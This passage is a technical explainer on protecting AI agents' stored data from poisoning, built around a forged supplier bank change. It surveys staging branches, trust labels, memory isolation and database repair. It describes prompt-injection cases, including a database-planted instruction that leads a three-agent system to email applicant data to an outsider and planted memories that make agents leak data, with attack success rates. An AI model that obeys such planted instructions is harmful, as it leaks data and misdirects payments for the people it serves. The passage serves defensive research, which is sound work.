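If a forged change to bank details passes the schema, the checksum and the filter, the company can still keep it out of the payment system for a while, record where it came from, and later repair what it changed. These steps don't require anyone to recognise the forgery when the agent writes it.

### Writing to a branch before publishing

The usual way to delay writes is a pattern data engineers call write-audit-publish. The agent writes to a staging area that ordinary readers cannot see, a program or a person audits the whole batch, and the system then publishes all of it or none. Until the system publishes a new batch, the payment system keeps reading the last published version of the supplier table.

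Auditing a batch can expose problems that no single record shows. If a company expects about 60 bank changes a year and an agent proposes 12 in one afternoon, the total is suspicious even if each change looks plausible. The auditor can also catch attacks split across several records, such as the false takeover of S00417. An attacker can space the records weeks apart, so the audit should also compare the batch with recently published records.

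Copying all the data for every agent would be slow and expensive, so recent systems use branches, an idea from the version-control program Git. A branch starts as a pointer to the existing data, and the system stores only what the agent changes. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a design in which agents read production data but write to a branch, and their tables reach production only if the whole run succeeds.

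*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at Bauplan, a company that sells a data platform. Agents work on branches, and a person can review each merge into production. The merge only changes pointers in a catalogue, so all the new tables appear together. In live use, 95% of new branches took no more than about 80 milliseconds to create, even at hundreds of thousands of branches a week. Only about ten merges in 100,000 conflicted with another change. But Bauplan's customers generate their tables from code, and conflicts would probably be more common in a supplier table that people and agents edit directly.

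An agent's work often involves more than tables. A bank change might update a database row, a file and a searchable memory, and publishing only one of them would leave the stores in disagreement. Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, built a layer that gives several stores one shared branch. It assigns each branch a range of whole numbers and labels each version of a record with the range in which it is visible. A branch reads at one position, f, and sees the version for which

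$$\text{low} \le f < \text{high}$$

Suppose production reads at position 50, and the agent's branch reads at position 2 and can write to positions 2 to 49. The row for S00417 covers positions 1 to 99, so both read the same account. When the agent changes the iban, Chronos removes positions 2 to 49 from the old version and adds a new version that covers them. Production still reads the old account at position 50, while the agent reads the new one at position 2.

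To publish a branch, Chronos saves its changes in every store but keeps them hidden. Once all the stores have saved them, a single update to a central database makes them visible together. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, ordinary operations took 1.12 to 1.75 times as long as in stores without versions. The design assumes that every query passes through the Chronos layer. An agent with its own database connection could read or change unpublished rows.

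Branches can also let unfinished work into production. Sheng and colleagues found one such case when they checked their design with Alloy, a language for finding flaws in models of software. A run fails after updating the first of several tables, and its branch stays open for debugging. Another agent starts a new branch from the failed one and later merges the new branch into production, which then has a mixture of old and new tables. Banning branches made from other branches would prevent this but would also remove a useful feature, so the researchers left the problem open. A company could instead refuse to merge any branch that descends from a failed or rejected one.

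### The cost of waiting

If the company publishes once a day, a record waits 12 hours on average and up to 24. That delay is acceptable for a note about quarterly invoices but not for an urgent request to stop a delivery.

Reviewers' time is scarcer. Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the next bottleneck, because agents can produce changes faster than people can check them. At one minute each, the supplier agent's 400 daily notes would take a reviewer six hours and 40 minutes. Reading a random sample of 40 would take 40 minutes, but if only one of the 400 notes were bad, the sample would include it 10% of the time. With ten bad notes, it would include at least one about 66% of the time. Sampling therefore works better against a repeated error than against one carefully chosen record.

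The length of the delay should depend on the harm a record could do. The company could publish ordinary notes a few minutes after the automatic checks, but hold a confirmed bank change for two more days and notify the supplier at the address already on file. The real supplier could then object before any money moved.

When the queue is long, people are tempted to use data that nobody has approved. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) reports that Bauplan's customers created over a million branches in one quarter, so several versions of a table are likely to exist at any time. It proposes letting users query across these versions instead of waiting for a merge. This could suit an analyst who needs a rough figure, but the payment system should read only the published version.

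### Recording where a value came from

Once the company publishes a record, anyone who relies on it needs to know its origin. The gate can store the provenance of the new iban beside the value:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| source | email 8841, from outside the company |
| agent | supplier_agent |
| session | 3 November, run 17 |
| derived from | no earlier stored record |
| confirmed by | nobody yet |

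The gate should fill in these fields from its own logs, because a misled model could name a false source. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a fuller example, in which a signed memory entry links to the user's request, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call that produced the content and the permission that allowed the write. If the company later finds a session was compromised, it can quarantine everything that session wrote.

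The labels also let the company apply Ding and colleagues' suggestion that some stored items should count only as evidence. The second agent could read the new IBAN and ask the finance staff about it, but the payment system would block payments to any account with an empty confirmation field.

The rule works as long as programs read the original row. If an agent reads the row and writes "S00417 now banks in Germany" in a new note, that note needs the same label.

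### Carrying labels through an agent's work

Information-flow control is a long-established method for this. It gives every value a label, and anything computed from several values receives a label at least as strict as each of theirs. FIDES, an agent design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, uses T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining them follows three rules:

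$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

A second label lists who may read a value. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Under these rules, one outside email makes a simple agent's whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks every consequential action the agent proposes. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable. The planning model receives the variable's name but not its contents, and can pass the name to a tool. As in the dual-LLM design, a separate model without tools can extract information from the email into another untrusted variable. If the planning model needs information from the email to choose its next step, the developer can limit that information to a yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list.

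In the supplier example, the planner would use the separate model to check whether the email requests a bank change. If the model returns yes, the planner would have the IBAN extracted into a variable and submit that variable as a change request. A policy that requires a trusted IBAN would stop the planner from writing that variable to the payment table.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against a basic agent. FIDES without its policies allowed 21, and no attack succeeded against either design once the policies were on. The policies also blocked legitimate work, as these completion rates without attacks show:

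| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the policies on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. Many of the remaining banking tasks failed by design, because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file made the context untrusted. An agent that handles supplier invoices would routinely face the same obstacle.

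The researchers had also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. The zero is therefore good evidence that the software enforces its labels, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing which fields future attacks will use. Microsoft has since put the design into a product, announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

CaMeL, another 2025 design, separates planning from data more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that writes a Python program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A second model processes the data, and the software that runs the program tracks which values depend on which and checks a policy before each tool call. An email can affect which of the program's existing paths the agent takes but cannot add a new one. *The LLMbda Calculus*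 (2026) gives a formal account in which a CaMeL label includes the set of sources that influenced a value. Such a label is more useful for repair than a single letter because an investigator can look for everything that came from email 8841.

A plan made in advance works badly when the agent has to change course. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that CaMeL had a near-zero attack rate on AgentDojo and still completed many tasks, but that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require it, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. CaMeL's performance dropped severely on these tasks, and Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *PerMIT* as zero utility. A company with fixed procedures would lose much less from planning in advance than one whose agents have to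 improvise.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database told the system to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put its summary into a request to the third agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user and sent the email.

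The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and labelled data through separate channels. In a wider benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Losing the labels therefore let few of the benchmark's attacks succeed, though an attack designed to exploit the loss did succeed. All these tests ran without CaMeL's data policies, so they measured whether attackers could change the agents' actions, not whether attackers could supply a false IBAN.

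### Keeping labels in stored memory

An attack on a persistent store may take effect months later, so the labels have to last as long as the records. PerMIT does this by hiding untrusted memories from the main agent, which receives only a reference to each one. A separate model with no tools searches the contents. Before an untrusted value can reach a sensitive tool, someone has to approve that exact value for that exact tool. Jiang and colleagues proved that the agent cannot bypass this approval, however it behaves, and checked the core of the proof by computer. The proof assumes that the software labels sources correctly and displays values faithfully.

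They also tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants a memory that later makes the agent leak data. The table compares PerMIT with an unprotected memory that retrieves records by search. The usefulness score is a harmonic mean over seven abilities, so it falls to zero if the agent loses any one of them.

| Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, PerMIT approving everything | Attack success, PerMIT with the model reviewing | Usefulness, unprotected | Usefulness, PerMIT with the model reviewing |
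|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

Few attacks succeeded even when PerMIT approved every request, so much of the protection came from separating the agent from its memories. Usefulness rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.4. The attack rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per setting, and a true success rate above 10% could still produce zero successes in 20 attempts.

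A PerMIT approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose or the other values in the same call. If staff approve supplier A's account for the payment tool, a misled agent could later use that account to pay supplier B's invoice. The company should therefore approve the supplier_id and the iban as a pair.

Approvals also take time, but users can share them. In a simulated community of 120 users, reusing other people's approvals saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. The simulation also showed that sharing becomes riskier when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might.

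### Where labels fail

Summaries are the hardest to trace, because a model can combine a contract, a forged email and an old note in one sentence. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's markers are lost once a value enters a model's conversation, for example through a summary. Dash and colleagues found that the prompts agents use to condense their history usually include no instruction to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. They know of no robust method in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from.

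A digital signature does not solve this, because the agent did write the summary. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore stores a graph that links each new memory to the ones that influenced it, with each link weighted by the strength of the influence. If every link back to an outside source is stronger than a threshold, the new memory counts as untrusted and cannot justify a sensitive action. In a simulation without live models, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack tested, while signatures alone stopped one.

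The threshold is difficult to set because estimated influence can weaken with each summary. Ouyang and Hou model a case in which the weight of the link at step K is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

The first link has a weight of 0.9, the fourth 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would still detect the attacker's influence after four summaries but miss it at the fifth. For chains of five, the recommended threshold is 0.10 or less, which would also preserve many weak links between harmless records.

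If the system keeps every link, the untrusted label spreads until it covers almost everything. Suppose 20% of the company's notes draw on outside text, and a weekly summary uses ten notes chosen independently. The chance that all ten are trusted is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about nine in ten summaries would be untrusted. A monthly summary of those summaries would almost never be trusted. Staff would then have to approve nearly everything, or would start ignoring the label.

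One response is to label smaller pieces of data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages, and giving a less restrictive label to documents with a verified signature. Another response is to look for signs that a source actually influenced the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises FIDES for treating any path from a source to an action as strong evidence of influence, and proposes a tool that also examines meaning, including across sessions. This would produce fewer unnecessary labels, but it again relies on a judgement that an attacker might be able to manipulate.

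Labels don't help when a trusted source is wrong. A finance employee may mistype an amount, or an attacker may take over a supplier's real email account. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT refers to a value's origin and authorisation, not to whether it is correct. A false value from a trusted source may do more harm, because later programs will use it without asking for confirmation.

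### Forcepoint's proposal for scoring memories

The security company Forcepoint proposed a simpler use of provenance in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the system would store each memory with its source, the type of source, a risk score and whether the user had confirmed it. Phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", would raise the score, as would an unfamiliar web domain, contact or vendor. Memories about payments, bank details or security settings would get extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicted an existing one, the system would hold the new one until the user confirmed it.

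According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the system could then reject a high-risk memory, quarantine it, ask the user about it or mark it as untrusted. This is a vendor's proposal based on rules of thumb, and neither article gives a detection or false-alarm rate. An attacker can easily avoid a phrase like "from now on". The extra weight for bank details is harder to evade, because a forged bank change has to mention an account. Every legitimate bank change would also score highly, but there are few enough for staff to review. TechRadar notes that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how much an agent trusts a memory that gets through.

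### Finding what a bad record changed

When the company discovers a poisoned record, it has to find every later write that used it. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu studied this problem for databases in *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002). A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit. Ordinary recovery can undo a transaction that fails halfway, but a malicious transaction may finish normally, and legitimate transactions may then use its results.

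Suppose the supplier agent stores the forged IBAN on Monday and leaves the amount_limit at 1,000 euros. Three more transactions follow before anyone notices:

| Transaction | What it reads | What it writes | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Monday: agent records the bank change | forged email | S00417's iban | Restore the old iban |
| T2, Tuesday: second agent prepares an invoice | S00417's iban | payee account on payment order 5521 | Reverse |
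| T3, Wednesday: budgeting program reserves money | S00417's amount_limit | reserve of 1,000 euros | Keep |
| T4, Thursday: employee corrects a phone number | S00122's phone number | S00122's phone number | Keep |

The links between them form a small dependency graph:

```
forged email --> T1: S00417 iban ----------> T2: account on order 5521
                     S00417 amount_limit --> T3: reserve for S00417
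                     S00122 phone ---------> T4: corrected phone
```

A transaction depends on an earlier one if it read a value that the earlier one wrote and that nobody had replaced in between. T2 depends on T1 because it copied the forged IBAN. T3 read the same supplier record, but only a field that T1 had not changed, so its result is still correct. The company has to restore the supplier's IBAN and reverse one derived value, the account on order 5521, before preparing the order again with the right account.

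This result depends on how much detail the log contains. If the log records only which rows each transaction read, T3 appears to depend on T1, and the repair would discard a correct reserve. Databases normally log writes to recover from a crash but do not usually keep a complete record of reads. The company has to start keeping one before an attack, because it cannot reliably reconstruct the reads afterwards.

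The repair must also preserve later corrections. If an employee had entered a new, genuine IBAN on Wednesday, restoring the value from before Monday would replace it with an outdated one. The simplest procedure stops other transactions while the repair runs. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu also designed versions that let new transactions continue.

Some transactions that depend on a bad one still contain useful work. *Rewriting histories* (2000) describes a way to save more of them than a dependency graph allows, by rearranging the recorded history. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 to a supplier's credit and a legitimate program later adds 50. The second transaction reads the false total, but the order of the two additions does not matter, so the repair can remove the 1,000 and keep the 50.

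Language models make the graph less precise. An agent may load 200 records and use only one, but the log shows that it read them all, so following every link would mark most of its later writes as suspect. The company can rerun a suspect task without the poisoned record and compare the results, though a model may give a different answer by chance. The graph can also miss links. If an employee reads the forged IBAN on a screen and types it into a spreadsheet, no database log will show the connection. Copies of poisoned data in new notes, which Yang and colleagues measured in agent memories, appear in the graph only if the system recorded which notes the agent had loaded.

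### Restoring a full backup

Restoring a full backup does not require a dependency graph, but it removes good writes along with the bad one. If the company restores Monday's early-morning backup on Friday, it gets rid of the forged IBAN and the wrong payment order but also loses the reserve, the corrected phone number and four days of notes (about 1,600). Staff or agents would have to enter these again and could make new mistakes.

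GitLake can return a single table to an earlier state without affecting the other tables, but this also discards any good changes made to that table since then. If a few records are wrong, the company can instead open the backup separately, look up the old IBAN and copy only that value. A full restoration makes more sense when an agent has deleted most of the database or the logs are too poor to show what it changed.

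### Actions that cannot be undone

A database can restore the old iban, but it cannot take back an email or money that has reached another bank. The company has to compensate with a new action that reduces the harm. Garcia-Molina and Salem set out a method for organising such actions in *Sagas* (1987). They divided a long piece of work into a series of smaller transactions, each with a compensating transaction that the developer writes in advance. If the work stops after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

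$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

For a supplier payment, the steps might be:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the payment order | Mark the order as cancelled |
| 2 | Transfer the money | Ask the bank to recall the transfer |
| 3 | Email the supplier that payment is on its way | Send a correction |

Compensation does not fully restore the earlier state. Cancelling an order in the company's own database comes close, but a request to recall a payment may achieve nothing if the attacker withdraws the money before the bank acts. The supplier will have read the first email even if a second one corrects it. Other people may also have acted on the result in the meantime.

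The company should therefore finish every check it can before the transfer, and briefly hold outgoing emails and payments in a queue, where it can still delete them. Limits on the number and size of payments keep the remaining losses small. The compensating steps also need protection, because an agent that can issue refunds freely gives an attacker another way to move money. Each step should have a unique identifier so that a retry after a network fault does not refund the same payment twice.

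### How deleted records come back

Correcting the supplier table may not stop the fraud. If the payment system caches bank details for 24 hours, it can keep paying the attacker for a day after the correction. A program that synchronises two systems may also treat the old copy as the newer one and write the forged IBAN back.

A deleted record can survive in a summary that repeats it in different words. Staff might delete the note about the German account but overlook a weekly summary that mentions it. A later agent could read the summary, see that the supplier record seems out of date and propose the same change again. The proposal would then appear to come from the company's own records instead of an outside email. The company therefore has to delete the summary too and write a new one from clean records.

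Poisoned data can also return through old branches. A branch that an agent opened on Tuesday still contains Monday's forged IBAN, and merging it the following week could put the IBAN back in production. After a repair, the company should close branches that started from the poisoned data or correct them the same way before merging them.

Backups can bring back a bad record months later. If the company restores its database in January after a disk failure, a backup made before the correction will contain the forged IBAN. Editing every old backup is usually impractical and could damage the copies the company needs most. A better method is to keep a separate list of repairs and apply it after every restoration, before any agent or payment program reconnects. The list should identify the record and the forged value, so the gate can also reject attempts to write it again.

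The company should begin a repair by suspending the compromised agent and any payments to the affected account, so that new writes don't add to the damage while staff trace the old ones. It can rehearse the repair by storing a harmless false record with a unique code word in a test copy and letting the agents work for a week. Staff then remove the record as they would in a real incident, clear the caches, restore an old backup and run the agents again. If the code word appears in any store or model input, the procedure has missed a copy.
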